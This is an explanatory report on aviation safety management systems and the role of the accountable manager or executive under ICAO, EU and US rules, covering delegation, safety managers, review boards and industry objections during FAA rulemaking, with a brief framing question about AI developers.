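# Accountable managers and safety management systems in aviation, and whether AI developers need an equivalent

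## What is a safety management system, and how did one named person come to answer for it?

A safety management system (SMS) is an aviation organisation's formal arrangement for finding hazards, controlling the risks they create, checking that the controls work and keeping staff trained and informed. Under standards set by the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), airlines, repair firms, airports, air traffic control providers, flight schools and aircraft manufacturers must have one. Each must also name one senior person, usually the chief executive, who answers for the system and cannot delegate that duty. European, British and Indian regulators call this person the accountable manager, while ICAO and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) use "accountable executive".

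The accountable manager and the safety management system (SMS) began separately. European regulators already included an accountable manager in their rules in the 1990s, as part of quality control. SMS became an international requirement for airlines only in 2006, and it incorporated the role. Whether companies that build advanced AI need a comparable role is a newer question, and any answer depends on what the aviation role consists of and what sustains it.

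### Who regulates whom

Aviation rules pass through three levels. The highest is ICAO, a United Nations body with 193 member states that works under the Chicago Convention of 1944. Its Council, made up of 36 of those states, adopts technical rules and publishes them as annexes to the Convention. Annex 19 is devoted to safety management. ICAO's rules bind governments, which write the laws that bind companies. ICAO itself cannot fine or ground an airline.

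Even governments have some leeway in applying ICAO's rules. ICAO's *Annex 19 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation* (2016) uses "shall" for a Standard, to which states "will conform", and "should" for a Recommended Practice, to which they "will endeavour to conform". A state that cannot meet a Standard must notify ICAO of the difference. The letter that accompanies ICAO's *Adoption of Amendment 2 to Annex 19* (2025) describes "a conditional binding force", meaning that a Standard binds a state to the extent that the state has not declared a difference. ICAO relies mainly on publicity and inspection to deal with states that fall short. It passes the declared differences on to other states, and since 1999 it has audited how well each member oversees its own industry.

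American repair stations show how much latitude states have in applying Annex 19. The annex obliges states to require an SMS of approved maintenance firms that serve international airlines, but *Safety Management Systems* (2024), the FAA rule that widened the American requirement, leaves repair stations out. The US accident investigator and the European regulator had both urged the FAA to include them, while two trade associations called the idea redundant and expensive. The FAA decided to continue collecting data and to keep its programme for repair stations voluntary; 24 had joined by October 2023. The European Union has applied an equivalent requirement to maintenance organisations since December 2022.

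An organisation needs a certificate from the regulator to operate, maintain or build aircraft. The state must confirm that the organisation meets the requirements before letting it start work, and must keep inspecting it afterwards. These checks cover the SMS. An airline's SMS must be acceptable to the state where the airline has its principal place of business, and a manufacturer's to the state with jurisdiction over the design or the final assembly. In the European Union, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) drafts common rules, the EU enacts them and national authorities issue most of the certificates. A company that loses its certificate loses its business, so the power to withdraw it usually gives the regulator more leverage than a fine.

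ICAO notes that nothing in Annex 19 transfers the company's responsibilities to the state. An airline is still responsible for its own risks after an inspector has accepted its SMS.

### The four components

ICAO divides an SMS into four components and splits those into twelve elements, which together form the minimum.

| Component | Elements in the 2016 edition of Annex 19 | What the company does |
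|---|---|---|
| Safety policy and objectives | Management commitment; safety accountability and responsibilities; appointment of key safety personnel; coordination of emergency response planning; documentation | Sets its aims in writing and settles who answers for them |
| Safety risk management | Hazard identification; risk assessment and mitigation | Looks for hazards, rates them and puts controls in place |
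| Safety assurance | Performance monitoring and measurement; management of change; continuous improvement | Checks that the controls work and watches for new risks |
| Safety promotion | Training and education; safety communication | Teaches staff their part and explains why procedures change |

The components alone could describe almost any well-meant safety programme, but the elements give an inspector specific things to ask for: a signed policy, the name of a safety manager, a manual, measures of performance and training records. Under "management of change", for instance, a company needs a process for spotting risks that may arise when it makes changes, such as introducing a new type of aircraft or reorganising a workshop.

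ICAO defines a hazard as a condition or object with the potential to cause or contribute to an accident or incident, and risk as the predicted probability and severity of what the hazard might lead to. Safety is the state in which the organisation has reduced its risks to an acceptable level and keeps them there. A safe airline therefore still carries risk, and somebody has to decide how much is acceptable. So the element on accountability obliges the company to define which levels of management may decide that a risk is tolerable, and to identify the accountable executive who answers for the whole system. ICAO distinguishes accountabilities, which are obligations that the holder may not delegate, from responsibilities, which are functions and activities that the holder may delegate.

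Companies and their lobbyists have sometimes asked regulators to require only some components of an SMS. When the FAA prepared its first SMS rule, the US Small Business Administration suggested limiting it to incident management, strategic decision-making and notification of incidents. The FAA's *Safety Management Systems for Domestic, Flag, and Supplemental Operations Certificate Holders* (2015) rejected the suggestion because it covered only part of safety assurance and none of the other components. EASA likewise holds that risk management, which engineers tend to regard as the real work, is not enough on its own. Risk assessments need information from a reporting system that staff will use, and clear rules about who decides what to do with the results.

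An SMS adds to the ordinary technical rules, and a company that has one must still follow them. It is meant to catch hazards that those rules miss. Regulators used to learn mostly from accidents, finding the cause of each one and then acting to prevent a repeat. Under an SMS, the company is supposed to find the cause before an accident happens.

### The loop at work

The FAA's 2024 rule includes a worked example meant to persuade small operators that they could run a safety management system with a notebook. The imaginary company flies air tours with two helicopters and four pilots, within 25 nautical miles of its home airport. The owner has signed its one-page safety policy, which hangs in the office and ends with a line in bold urging staff to speak up about anything unsafe. After a flight, a pilot reports a new, unmarked power line across a canyon on the tour route.

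That report starts the risk management process. The operator works out where the line runs and how high it hangs relative to the flight path, then calls the power company. The cable is half an inch thick, and because of manufacturing delays nobody knows when the markers will go up. The operator records all of this in the notebook. Hitting the line would be catastrophic, and the likelihood is high because the tour passes through that spot. The operator therefore rates the tour as unacceptable on a risk matrix, a grid that combines severity with likelihood. The operator then plans a detour and talks to employees or other operators to judge whether the remaining risk would be acceptable.

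An informal safety effort might well stop there, but under an SMS the operator must then check the detour, by tracking the flights or auditing the new procedure, and record the result. Each pilot also gets a memo at check-in explaining the hazard and the change of route.

The example makes the system look a little better than it is, because the hazard is easy to see, the remedy is a detour, and the owner who signed the policy can presumably order it the same afternoon and accept any lost bookings. Many airlines are very different. In January 2012 the FAA counted 90 airlines that its 2015 rule would cover. A third had ten aeroplanes or fewer, but a tenth had more than 270. In a company of that size, the pilot who reports a hazard, the analyst who rates it, the planner who sets the schedule and the executive who sets the budget may never meet.

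The FAA waived the requirements on employee reporting and on designating various managers for operations where one pilot does everything, from refuelling to making the financial decisions that affect flight safety, because the same person would fill every post. When those jobs are divided among more people, it becomes more important that someone has a duty to coordinate them.

### Why the duty sits at the top

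The case for giving that duty to a senior executive starts with accident investigation. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent American investigator, first recommended safety management systems (SMS) in 1997, and its early recommendations were aimed at shipping. In later investigations of aviation and other transport accidents, it cited organisational factors that had contributed. From 2007 to 2021 it made 18 recommendations about SMS in aviation, eight of them to the FAA. The FAA accepted this diagnosis, and in its 2015 rule it credited SMS with addressing "underlying organizational issues" that may result in accidents.

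A crew may fly tired because the roster is tight, or a mechanic may hurry a check because the shift is two people short. The pilot and the mechanic are the last to touch the aircraft, but neither they nor the safety department set the roster or the headcount. EASA tells operators to assess how each reorganisation and management decision would affect safety, including decisions about money and personnel. Anyone who is to answer for such decisions needs authority over them, and in most companies very few people have authority over them all. In *AMC1 145.A.30(a) Personnel requirements*, the UK Civil Aviation Authority's guidance for maintenance firms, the accountable manager is normally the chief executive, who has overall, and in particular financial, responsibility for running the organisation.

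The investigators' findings are a good reason to manage safety across the whole company, but they give weaker support for making one named person responsible for it. "Organisational factors" is a broad heading that covers muddled procedures and poor communication as well as thin budgets. A regulator could in principle have given the duty to a board or a committee instead. Naming one person has an obvious attraction, though, because committee members can each blame the others.

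Not everyone in the industry accepts that safety comes before money. The FAA's 2024 rule required every covered company to adopt a code of ethics that makes safety its highest priority. Congress had asked for this only from manufacturers, after two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed. The National Business Aviation Association objected that a company's highest priority is to sustain the business through profit, balanced against appropriate control of risk. It and Piper Aircraft proposed calling safety a "core value" instead. The FAA kept its wording. It granted that no company can eliminate risk, but held that safety must not give way when it conflicts with other considerations. A chief executive who is also the accountable executive faces this conflict directly, answering to the regulator for safety and to the owners for profit.

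### From quality control to safety management

The accountable manager role developed in Europe. The Joint Aviation Authorities (JAA), a group of national regulators, began in 1970 with common certification codes for large aeroplanes and engines, and extended its work to maintenance and flight operations after 1987, according to Sassofia (2012), an aviation training firm. Its maintenance code, JAR-145, is the most likely origin of the role. Williams (1999), then the JAA's maintenance director, says in *JAR-145* that the code was first published in 1991. Sources differ on when it took effect. Sassofia gives 1 January 1992, while FlightGlobal's *Approval of Maintenance Organisations* gives January 1994, perhaps because FlightGlobal was describing the code as European Union law.

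Part-145, the EU rule that descends from JAR-145, defines the accountable manager largely by financial authority. This person has the corporate authority to ensure that the firm can finance the maintenance its customers require and carry it out to standard. The 1991 text was probably similar.

The airline code, JAR-OPS 1, came later and was first issued in March 1998, according to Sassofia. Its wording is firmer. The paragraph reproduced in Sassofia (2019) required an airline to set up a quality system and designate a quality manager, who monitored whether staff followed the required procedures and whether those procedures were adequate. The results had to go to the accountable manager. That manager was therefore already receiving audit findings before anyone asked the airline to look for hazards systematically. EASA built its own SMS rules on this arrangement. It describes them as adding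 risk management to the management system that operators already had, and it kept internal audit as an essential part.

In March 2006, ICAO amended Annex 6, which covers the operation of aircraft, to make states require an SMS of every airline in international commercial service. Two conferences in Montréal, in 2006 and 2010, then recommended a separate annex on safety management. The Council adopted Annex 19 on 25 February 2013, and it applied to states from 14 November that year. The first edition mostly collected provisions from six other annexes. The second, adopted in 2016 and applicable from November 2019, changed more of the substance. It extended SMS requirements to makers of engines and propellers and strengthened the legal protection of safety reports and the people who file them.

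The United States took longer. The FAA began a voluntary pilot project in 2007, and in July 2009 it asked the public whether airlines, charter operators, manufacturers, flight schools and repair stations should all have an SMS. In August 2010 Congress ordered a rule for airlines alone, with a deadline of 30 July 2012. The FAA dropped the other groups from its plans to meet the deadline, but still missed it by about two and a half years. The rule, issued in January 2015, gave airlines three years to comply and required each to designate an accountable executive with ultimate responsibility for the safety of its operations. The FAA justified the rule partly by counting past accidents that it thought an SMS could have mitigated. By 2018 every airline under the rule had an SMS that the FAA accepted.

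Manufacturers became subject to SMS rules after the 737 MAX crashes. A joint review in 2019 by the FAA, NASA and several foreign regulators recommended that the FAA encourage manufacturers to have a safety function, such as an SMS, that is independent of the people who design the aircraft. In December 2020 Congress went further and made an SMS compulsory for companies that hold both a design approval and a production approval. The FAA's rule of April 2024 implemented this and, at the agency's discretion, added commuter and charter operators and commercial air tours. Existing companies have 36 months from 28 May 2024 to comply, so some are still building their systems.

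The 2024 rule also requires a company that finds a hazard to notify the other companies whose work bears on it. In the FAA's example, an airline's pilots keep noticing small faults in the flight controls. The airline tells the manufacturer, which traces the faults to a badly calibrated tool on its assembly line. The manufacturer corrects the tool, identifies other aircraft that may have the same defect and sends maintenance instructions to their operators.

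ICAO's Council changed the international standard again on 23 June 2025, when it adopted Amendment 2 to Annex 19, which applies from 26 November 2026. The amendment extends SMS to certified operators of remotely piloted aircraft on international flights, to the firms that maintain those aircraft, and to certified heliports. ICAO also recommends that states periodically review whether other sectors, such as ground handling, need an SMS. The amendment also requires companies to support their SMS with a description of their own system, including the points where it meets other organisations, and to look for hazards at those points.

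Regulators face more changes. The 2016 text only recommended that states review the safety performance of individual companies. States must now monitor that performance and periodically assess each company's SMS. ICAO also dropped the requirement that each state establish an "acceptable level of safety performance" for its aviation system, which some states had struggled to do. It now asks states to choose indicators and track them, and expects the new performance measures to take two to five years to become established.

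The clause on the accountable executive has the same wording as in 2016, but the heading above it, which names the first component of an SMS, has changed from "safety policy and objectives" to "safety policy, objectives and resources".

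## What do the rules require of the accountable manager?

ICAO requires each company to identify an executive who is "accountable on behalf of the organization" for implementing and maintaining an effective SMS. This clause does not mention resources, although the new heading does. The executive also signs the safety policy, which must include a clear statement about providing the necessary resources. ICAO does not specify how much power over money, staff or flying the executive needs. It leaves that to governments, and the European Union and the United States have set different requirements.

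The main test in the EU rule for airlines, ORO.GEN.210, is financial authority. The rule appears with its official guidance in EASA's *GM3 ORO.GEN.200(a)(3) Management system*. The American rule, 14 CFR 5.25, is in the *Safety policy* provisions of the Code of Federal Regulations. It sets four tests for the post and lists its duties.

| | ICAO Annex 19, Appendix 2 | EU rule ORO.GEN.210 | US rule 14 CFR 5.25 |
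|---|---|---|---|
| Answers for | An effective SMS | An effective management system | The safety performance of the company's operations |
| Money | No test, but signs a policy that promises resources | Can ensure that activities "can be financed and carried out" | Controls the financial resources |
| Staff | No test | No separate test | Controls the human resources |
| Operations | No test | Can ensure that activities meet the requirements | Is the final authority |
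| Other jobs | Allowed | Not mentioned | Allowed |

### How the definitions differ

The current American wording dates from the FAA's 2024 rule. A company must identify an accountable executive who:

- "is the final authority over operations" that its certificate or letter of authorization allows
- "controls the financial resources required for the operations"
- "controls the human resources required for the operations"
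- "retains ultimate responsibility for the safety performance of the operations"

The rule refers to the company as a "person", which in American aviation law can mean a firm as well as an individual. The previous wording, "certificate holder" (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024), would not fit the air tour operators that the rule now covers, because they fly under a letter of authorization.

ICAO's executive answers for the safety management system, while the American executive answers for how safely the company operates. If an airline had every process in place and still had a bad year for safety, only the American executive would plainly have to answer for it, on the wording alone. A companion rule narrows this gap in Europe. Britain's version, the UK CAA's *ORO.GEN.200 Management system*, requires an operator's lines of accountability to include "a direct safety accountability of the accountable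 manager". Britain has also kept the EU definition of the post, word for word, in the UK CAA's *ORO.GEN.210 Personnel requirements*.

The two rules also treat money differently. A European accountable manager needs enough authority to ensure that the company can pay for its activities and carry them out properly. Someone who can reliably get the money from a colleague might meet that requirement, but the American executive has to control the money. In comments on the FAA's November 2010 proposal, the aircraft maker Cessna and the consultancy Futron asked the agency either to define the executive's authority over operations and resources more clearly or to drop it. The FAA replied in its 2015 final rule that the executive must be able to organise, direct and control the airline's activities, and to allocate resources that make safety controls effective. The executive therefore needs the power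 to move money to a safety problem, as well as to approve an annual budget.

The Code of Federal Regulations defines the accountable person separately for American airports, as an individual whom the certificate holder designates to run the airport's SMS on its behalf and who controls the staff and money for operations under the certificate. This definition could be awkward to apply where a city owns the airport and an elected council votes on its budget.

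The duties are more alike than the definitions. In the United States, the accountable executive must make sure that the SMS works in every relevant part of the company. The executive also develops and signs the safety policy, communicates it to staff, regularly reviews it and the company's safety performance, and orders action when performance is substandard. If the company needs an emergency response plan, the executive approves it. In Europe, according to EASA, the accountable manager signs a statement that the operator will always follow the requirements and its own documentation. The people nominated by the operator to keep it in compliance answer to the accountable manager. The manager also receives the findings of internal compliance checks, so that someone with authority can make sure the company corrects the faults.

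The American rule does not define "regularly". When the University of Southern California's engineering school suggested an annual review of the safety policy, the FAA replied that neither Annex 19 nor its own rule sets an interval for everyone. Each company chooses an interval that suits it and writes it into the policy. An inspector can then hold the executive to that interval, but the company has some freedom to choose a long one.

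### What can the accountable manager hand over?

ICAO's binding clause requires one identified executive to be accountable. A Note to Appendix 2 says that this executive may delegate responsibilities but not accountabilities. The Note explains how to read the clause but does not itself bind states, because ICAO's own conventions exclude Notes from the Standards.

National rules do not follow ICAO's vocabulary either. Europe's ORO.GEN.210 makes the accountable manager "responsible" for the management system, and under the American rule the executive retains "ultimate responsibility". Under ICAO's definitions, either person could delegate these duties, but regulators intend that they cannot. The European rules prevent delegation with the phrase "direct safety accountability", and the American rule does so with the words "retains" and "ultimate".

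Other people in the company are also accountable for safety. ICAO requires lines of safety accountability throughout the organisation, including direct accountability for senior managers. American companies must define the accountability of every manager, and of employees, in their safety policy. They must also identify which levels of management may accept a safety risk. The FAA's *AC 120-92D* (2024), an advisory document on how to comply, recommends giving these decisions to operational managers or "process owners", the people who make sure a particular process works safely. Some process owners do not appear as managers on the organisation chart. The FAA wants them to be accountable for accepting and reducing risks because they run the processes in which those risks arise.

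So the accountable manager may delegate even risk acceptance, probably the most consequential decision in the system. Suppose an airline's maintenance director has authority to postpone certain inspections, and postpones one so that an aircraft can fly during a busy holiday week. The director is accountable for that decision. But the accountable manager is still responsible for how the company is organised, staffed and supervised. He or she must therefore answer for whether the director should have had that authority and whether the hangar had enough mechanics to do the inspection on time. If the director had postponed several inspections that year, the accountable manager must also answer for whether he or she saw the figures and acted on them.

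The American rule divides the work along similar lines. The executive must designate managers to coordinate the SMS, help identify hazards, monitor risk controls, promote safety and report back. A safety manager usually does this work. The executive still signs the policy, conducts the reviews, has the power to order corrections, and controls money and staff. The executive must also "ensure" that the SMS works. Other people can do nearly all of the work this involves, but the executive has to know whether they are doing it.

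An executive can therefore properly delegate the work to capable people, but still has to read their reports. Never asking for reports means abandoning the duty to review safety performance, even if the organisation chart looks the same.

The FAA's 2024 rule allows a company to hire a contractor to develop its SMS, train its staff and operate some parts of the system, and the FAA expected more firms to offer SMS services. But a company cannot delegate the accountable executive's roles and responsibilities to a contractor, and it remains fully responsible for complying with the rule. A contractor would struggle to meet the tests for the role anyway, since few companies would give an outside consultant control of their staff and money.

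The same principle applies to the work airlines contract out, including refuelling, de-icing, baggage loading and much of their training. The FAA decided in 2015 that airlines need not require their contractors to have an SMS, but that no contract relieves an airline of its own responsibilities. In Europe, an operator must make sure that the services it buys meet the requirements, and must include their hazards in its own risk management. From 27 March 2028, EASA guidance will add that ground handling firms remain accountable themselves when they work for an airline. The airline will still have ultimate responsibility for the service, so the regulator will be able to hold both organisations to account.

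### The dispute over having only one

When the FAA proposed its first SMS rule, some in the industry objected to concentrating the role in one person. Bombardier, the Canadian aircraft maker, complained that the proposal did not let companies divide tasks among several executives or other managers to suit the company's size and complexity. The Air Transport Association, which represented the large American airlines, wanted the FAA to remove the executive's responsibility for implementing the SMS. Together with the National Air Carriers Association and the Regional Airline Association, it argued that the company's safety representative was better suited to this job. The Air Line Pilots Association, the pilots' union, supported a single accountable executive.

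Futron, by contrast, wanted the accountable executive to be outside the normal safety chain and directly involved in operations. On this view, the person who answers for safety should be someone who decides what the airline does, and the safety staff should advise them.

The FAA still required a "single, identifiable person" with final authority and responsibility for the airline's safety performance, so Bombardier got no flexibility over that role. It did get much of the flexibility it wanted over tasks. The proposal had required a single management representative to coordinate the SMS, and several commenters questioned why there should be only one. The final rule lets the airline designate "sufficient management personnel" instead. At a small airline, the accountable executive might do this work alongside other duties, while a large airline might have a team with its own leader.

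The airline associations were right that a chief executive doesn't have the time or, usually, the expertise to build an SMS. But their proposal would have moved the duty away from the person with the power to fulfil it. A safety representative can find that fatigue reports are rising and recommend hiring more pilots, but if the airline refuses, it makes little sense to hold the representative accountable for the result. Under the final rule, the representative can do the work, but the executive is still accountable for refusing the recommendation.

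The FAA reasoned that a single accountable executive ensures that executive management is closely involved in overseeing safety. This explains why the role should be senior, but not why only one person should hold it, since two senior executives could also be closely involved. The better argument is that one person needs the final say when departments disagree. The FAA did not compare airlines that had one accountable executive with airlines that shared the role.

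The Small UAV Coalition, which represents drone companies, raised the question again in the 2024 rulemaking. It asked why one individual had to meet all four tests when some companies have a chief financial officer or chief human resources officer who might oversee a particular function better. The FAA referred to the suggestions in its advisory circulars on designating the executive and did not dispute the objection.

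The coalition's argument has an answer, though. An operator might need three more technicians before it can safely expand its flights. If the finance chief controls the money, the personnel chief controls hiring and the operations chief controls the schedule, each can do a reasonable job and the flights can still expand without the technicians. A person with authority over all three can hire the technicians or delay the expansion, and cannot blame a colleague if neither happens. The coalition is still right that nobody in a large company personally controls both the accounts and the hiring. The tests therefore make sense only if "controls" includes authority over the executives who run each one, which points strongly to the chief executive.

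The National Business Aviation Association (NBAA), which represents companies that use business aircraft, complained that the American role was less flexible than ICAO's. It was right about the wording, since ICAO's has no tests of control over money or staff. The FAA answered that national rules can vary as long as they include every element of ICAO's framework. A stricter definition of the post is compatible with that condition. The FAA's reply did not address whether the extra strictness improves safety.

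### Who should hold the post?

None of the three definitions names a job title. The chief executive is the obvious choice, and the normal one under British guidance for maintenance firms. EASA advises that the accountable manager should have overall responsibility for running the organisation. It also allows someone other than the chief executive to hold the post, but says the regulator should then be satisfied that this person has direct access to the chief executive and "the necessary air operations funding allocation".

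If the accountable manager is not the chief executive, the most likely alternative is the chief operating officer, as at IndiGo, India's largest airline. This choice makes sense because the chief operating officer knows the schedule, the crews and the maintenance backlog, and sees safety reports in context. The chief executive of a large airline may spend much of the week on investors, aircraft orders and governments, and an accountable manager needs time to do more than sign documents.

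A manager whose budget is set by someone else may be unable to pay for a safety measure when a hazard appears between budgets. Phoenix Air Group, an American operator, told the FAA that some of its risk controls had cost nothing, while others had required it to modify aircraft. Those modifications added hundreds of thousands of dollars to the cost of each installation and took each aircraft out of service for many weeks. An operating chief may have to ask the chief executive for that much money. This may be acceptable under the European guidance, since the operating chief has direct access to the chief executive for such occasions. It is harder to defend under the American rule, because an executive who must ask permission for a large safety expense does not fully control the financial resources, and one whom the chief executive can overrule about flying is not the final authority.

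Subsidiaries raise a similar problem. Many airlines belong to groups in which a parent company sets budgets and owns or leases the aircraft, while each subsidiary has its own certificate. The American tests apply to operations under that certificate, and the parent's chief executive may know little about the subsidiary's daily flying, so the head of the subsidiary is the natural candidate. But the parent can cut the subsidiary's budget, and neither ORO.GEN.210 nor 14 CFR 5.25 mentions parent companies.

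EASA's two conditions could serve as a rough guide here, although they concern the operator's own chief executive. The head of the subsidiary would need a sufficient budget and direct access to the people who can increase it. Written authority to spend on urgent safety work without asking first would also help. Otherwise, the regulator can question the named manager, but an unnamed person at the parent company may make the decision that matters.

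Even a subsidiary head with no spare money can stop flights. The European wording requires the accountable manager to ensure that activities can be financed and carried out in accordance with the requirements, and the manager can do this by reducing the activities. If the parent company will not pay for enough trained crew, the manager can cut the number of flights until the existing crew is sufficient. But a manager who grounds aircraft to force the parent to pay takes a considerable personal risk, and the definitions of the post include no protection against dismissal.

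These definitions emphasize power more than knowledge of aviation. EASA expects an applicant for an airline certificate to tell the authority the accountable manager's name, position, relevant qualifications and experience, and how the manager will make sure activities are financed. The American definition requires no particular qualifications or experience, although the executive must take SMS training. This suits a chief executive with a background in finance or law, who can hire people with technical knowledge but may depend heavily on them to explain which risks are serious.

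### Profit and safety in the same hands

ICAO allows a safety manager to take on other duties only if they create no conflict of interest. It sets no such condition for the accountable executive, who is accountable "irrespective of other functions", a phrase the American definition also contains. Such a condition would exclude almost everyone suitable for the role, because the people who control an airline's money usually answer for its profits as well.

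The 2024 dispute over the code of ethics shows how regulators handle this conflict. The NBAA objected to calling safety a company's "highest priority" in the code, which the accountable executive has to sign because it is part of the safety policy.

Two manufacturers' groups, the General Aviation Manufacturers Association and the Aerospace Industries Association, feared that people could misread the phrase as a new standard of care, the measure courts use to judge negligence. They suggested that companies instead declare compliance with the applicable safety standards to be their highest priority. A division of Collins Aerospace, a parts maker, pointed out that the FAA itself sometimes allows aircraft to keep flying temporarily with certain faults or failures to comply. That practice would be hard to explain if safety literally always came first.

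The manufacturers' suggestion would have demanded much less of the executive, who could have focused on profit once the company complied with the technical rules. But an SMS exists largely to find hazards that those rules miss, and a promise to comply with the rules would not cover those hazards.

The FAA kept the phrase but said it was not creating a new standard of care or performance requirement. It did acknowledge a new expectation that companies put safety before other concerns when they operate their SMS. It also said that the code makes staff aware that safety is a "core value", the term the NBAA and Piper had proposed, and that a company should reduce risk as far as practicable.

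On this reading, the executive does not have to spend without limit, and can presumably choose the cheaper of two controls if both reduce a risk to an acceptable level. But the executive may not use the cost of a remedy as a reason to accept a risk that the company's own process has found unacceptable. The weak point is the judgement about what is acceptable. If subordinates know what the company can afford and rate a risk as acceptable to begin with, an executive under financial pressure never has to reject a safety recommendation openly. Section 5.25 does not address this problem or the executive's pay and bonuses.

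Separating the roles would also have a drawback. A safety executive with no commercial duties could judge risks more impartially, but would have to persuade somebody else to pay for every remedy. Regulators have instead given both roles to one person, who has the power to resolve conflicts between them in favour of safety. This is reasonable if that person receives honest information and somebody outside the company checks the result. If either is missing, giving a commercial decision-maker the additional title changes little.

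Safety can compete with patient care as well as with profit. LifeFlight of Maine, an air ambulance service, told the FAA that neither public health programmes nor private insurers account for the cost of an SMS when they pay for flights. The FAA conceded that uncovered costs could reduce profit or service. An accountable executive in that position may have to weigh spending on safety against flights for patients who need them.

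The conflict is greatest in small companies. In Europe, an operator with 20 or fewer full-time staff can usually run a simpler management system, and its accountable manager may also take on compliance monitoring after demonstrating the relevant competence. EASA still expects people not to audit work they are responsible for. A small charter firm whose owner sells the flights, pays the mechanics and signs the safety policy may therefore need an outside auditor.

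## What do the safety manager and the safety review board do?

The accountable manager of a large airline cannot personally check every hangar and crew roster for hazards. Under European guidance, the company also has a safety manager, a safety review board of senior managers and, usually, one or more safety action groups closer to the daily work. A separate compliance monitoring manager runs internal audits. The heads of departments such as flight operations and maintenance still make most decisions about risk.

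| Person or group | Main work | Decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Accountable manager | Chairs the review board and receives audit findings | Money, staffing and the largest risks |
| Safety review board | Reviews safety performance | Safety strategy and whether resources are adequate |
| Safety action group | Deals with particular risks and changes | How to put safety actions into practice |
| Department heads | Run flying, maintenance, training and other areas | Whether to accept risks in their own area, up to a set level |
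| Safety manager | Runs the SMS from day to day | None about operations; advises those who make them |
| Compliance monitoring manager | Checks that the company follows the rules | What to audit and what to report as a fault |

Other rules require less. ICAO requires a safety manager but does not mention a review board. The American rule does not require either by name. It requires only enough designated managers to coordinate the SMS and report on it.

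### The safety manager

The UK CAA's *AMC1 ORO.GEN.200(a)(1) Management system*, which has the same wording as EASA's guidance for airlines, calls the safety manager the "focal point" for the SMS. If several people share the work, the accountable manager must identify which of them holds the post. The safety manager's seven functions are to:

- help managers identify hazards and analyse and manage risks
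- monitor whether the company carries out the measures in its safety action plan
- report periodically on safety performance
- maintain the safety management documents
- ensure that safety training is available and meets acceptable standards
- advise on safety matters
- ensure that the company starts internal investigations of accidents and other occurrences, and follows them up

Most of this work is help and administration, and the FAA says explicitly that its equivalent managers do no more. It does not expect them to "own" the SMS or accept risks on behalf of a department, because they may not be best qualified to judge those risks. For example, a safety manager who trained as a pilot may know little about battery maintenance, which the manager of the battery shop deals with every day.

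A further worry is that other managers will stop thinking about safety if one person appears to own it. In ECAST's *Organisational Structures* (2008), a working group of regulators and industry bodies reviewed the available advice. It found that the International Air Transport Association, the airlines' trade body, held department heads, rather than the safety manager, responsible for safety performance. Canada's regulator similarly warned small operators not to let staff see the safety officer as the only person responsible for safety.

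None of these texts gives the safety manager the power to stop a flight, ground an aircraft or veto a schedule. ICAO's *Sample Job Description for a Safety Manager* (2017) describes the post's authority most fully. The safety manager may audit any aspect of the operation and investigate internal safety events, but does both "under the direction of the accountable executive", and also deals with the aviation authority on that executive's behalf. A company could presumably give its safety manager the power to stop operations, since these texts don't forbid it, but no regulator could cite them to require it.

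The safety manager's advisory role is consistent with the principle that whoever controls the money and the schedule should answer for the result. A safety manager with a veto would share that accountability, and department heads might propose risky plans and wait to see whether the safety manager objected. But managers can ignore an adviser, and ICAO tries to compensate for this in its job description by giving the post rank. The post should be in senior management, and neither lower than nor subservient to the production or operational functions. ICAO also asks for someone with the confidence to speak directly to the accountable executive.

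Direct access is therefore the safety manager's main source of influence, but the FAA's 2015 rule requires only that the designated managers regularly report to the accountable executive. When it issued the rule, the FAA wrote that these managers "must" be independent enough to have direct access to the executive, and its 2024 advisory circular says that they "should" have direct access. An inspector could easily object if there were no reports, but it would be harder to object to reports that arrive on time after a vice-president has edited them.

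Regulators have disagreed about whether the safety manager should routinely report directly to the top executive. According to ECAST, a 2008 draft of ICAO's safety management manual routed the safety manager's formal communications through the review board and action group, with a "backdoor" line to the accountable executive that would rarely be used. British guidance for air traffic control, by contrast, called for a direct reporting line to the chief executive on safety matters.

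ECAST's group also asked European airlines how they handled this, and nine replied. Seven had safety departments that reported directly to the accountable manager, but only two mentioned formal meetings between them. At one national flag carrier, the head of safety and security worked near the chief executive's office and spoke to the chief executive almost every day. Nine airlines are too few to represent the industry, and the survey came before the current European rules. The group nevertheless thought the informality was a weakness, and recommended communication that is "formal, regular and documented". A written report may take longer than a conversation, but it makes it much harder for an accountable manager to claim later not to have known about a problem.

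### The safety review board

The safety review board is a high-level committee that helps the accountable manager with strategic questions about safety. The accountable manager chairs it, and the heads of the functional areas are its members. According to the UK CAA, the board should monitor safety performance against the company's policy and objectives, whether managers take safety action on time, and how well the safety management processes work.

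The board should also ensure that the company allocates appropriate resources to achieve the safety performance it has set itself. This duty makes the choice of chair important, because department heads compete for the same budget and each can plausibly say that another department should pay for a remedy. A chair who controls the whole budget can settle the argument in the meeting. If a deputy without that control regularly chaired the board, it could agree that a department needs more mechanics but then have to ask somebody else to fund them. The UK CAA's *AMC1 21.A.139(a) Production management system*, which applies to aircraft manufacturers, leaves some room for a deputy by requiring the accountable manager to chair the board only "normally".

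Oddly, the guidance for airlines doesn't require the safety manager to attend meetings of the safety review board. The safety manager "may attend, as appropriate", and may give the accountable manager whatever information is necessary for decisions based on safety data. Unlike the department heads on the board, a full-time safety manager has no flights to operate or aircraft to return to service. Without the safety manager, the board would hear about each department's safety mainly from the person who runs it.

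In ECAST's worked examples, the safety manager meets with the company's senior managers. At an imaginary airline with 40,000 employees, the chief executive chairs a quarterly board attended by the general managers and a full-time safety director who is independent of operations. At a charter company with fewer than a thousand staff, the managing director chairs a quarterly meeting of the directors and the safety manager, who has no supporting team.

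The FAA lets companies choose their own safety committees. In 2015 it reported that large airlines in its voluntary project typically had a safety committee in each division, chaired by a senior vice-president and supported by a working group of safety and quality staff. Most also had a company-wide committee that included the most senior managers. Medium-sized airlines often combined the supporting work under a director of safety. The FAA thought committees set up as needed might be enough for small airlines.

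Quarterly meetings are too infrequent to deal with a confusing loading procedure or a badly lit parking stand, so EASA suggests safety action groups for such problems. Under its guidance for flight training organisations, which describes the safety manager and the board in the same terms as the airline guidance, a group may be permanent or temporary and may act on the board's behalf. Its members are managers, supervisors and operational staff, who resolve the risks the company has identified, assess how operational changes affect safety, and make sure safety actions meet their deadlines. In ECAST's charter company, the group meets monthly and senior operational managers take turns as chair, while the safety manager takes the minutes and tracks the actions.

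The action group is also where cabin crew or mechanics are most likely to have a say in decisions. During the FAA's first SMS rulemaking, the Association of Flight Attendants complained that the proposal treated these employees only as sources of reports. The FAA agreed that their participation was essential and noted that some airlines included them in decision-making, but it did not require companies to give them a seat on any committee.

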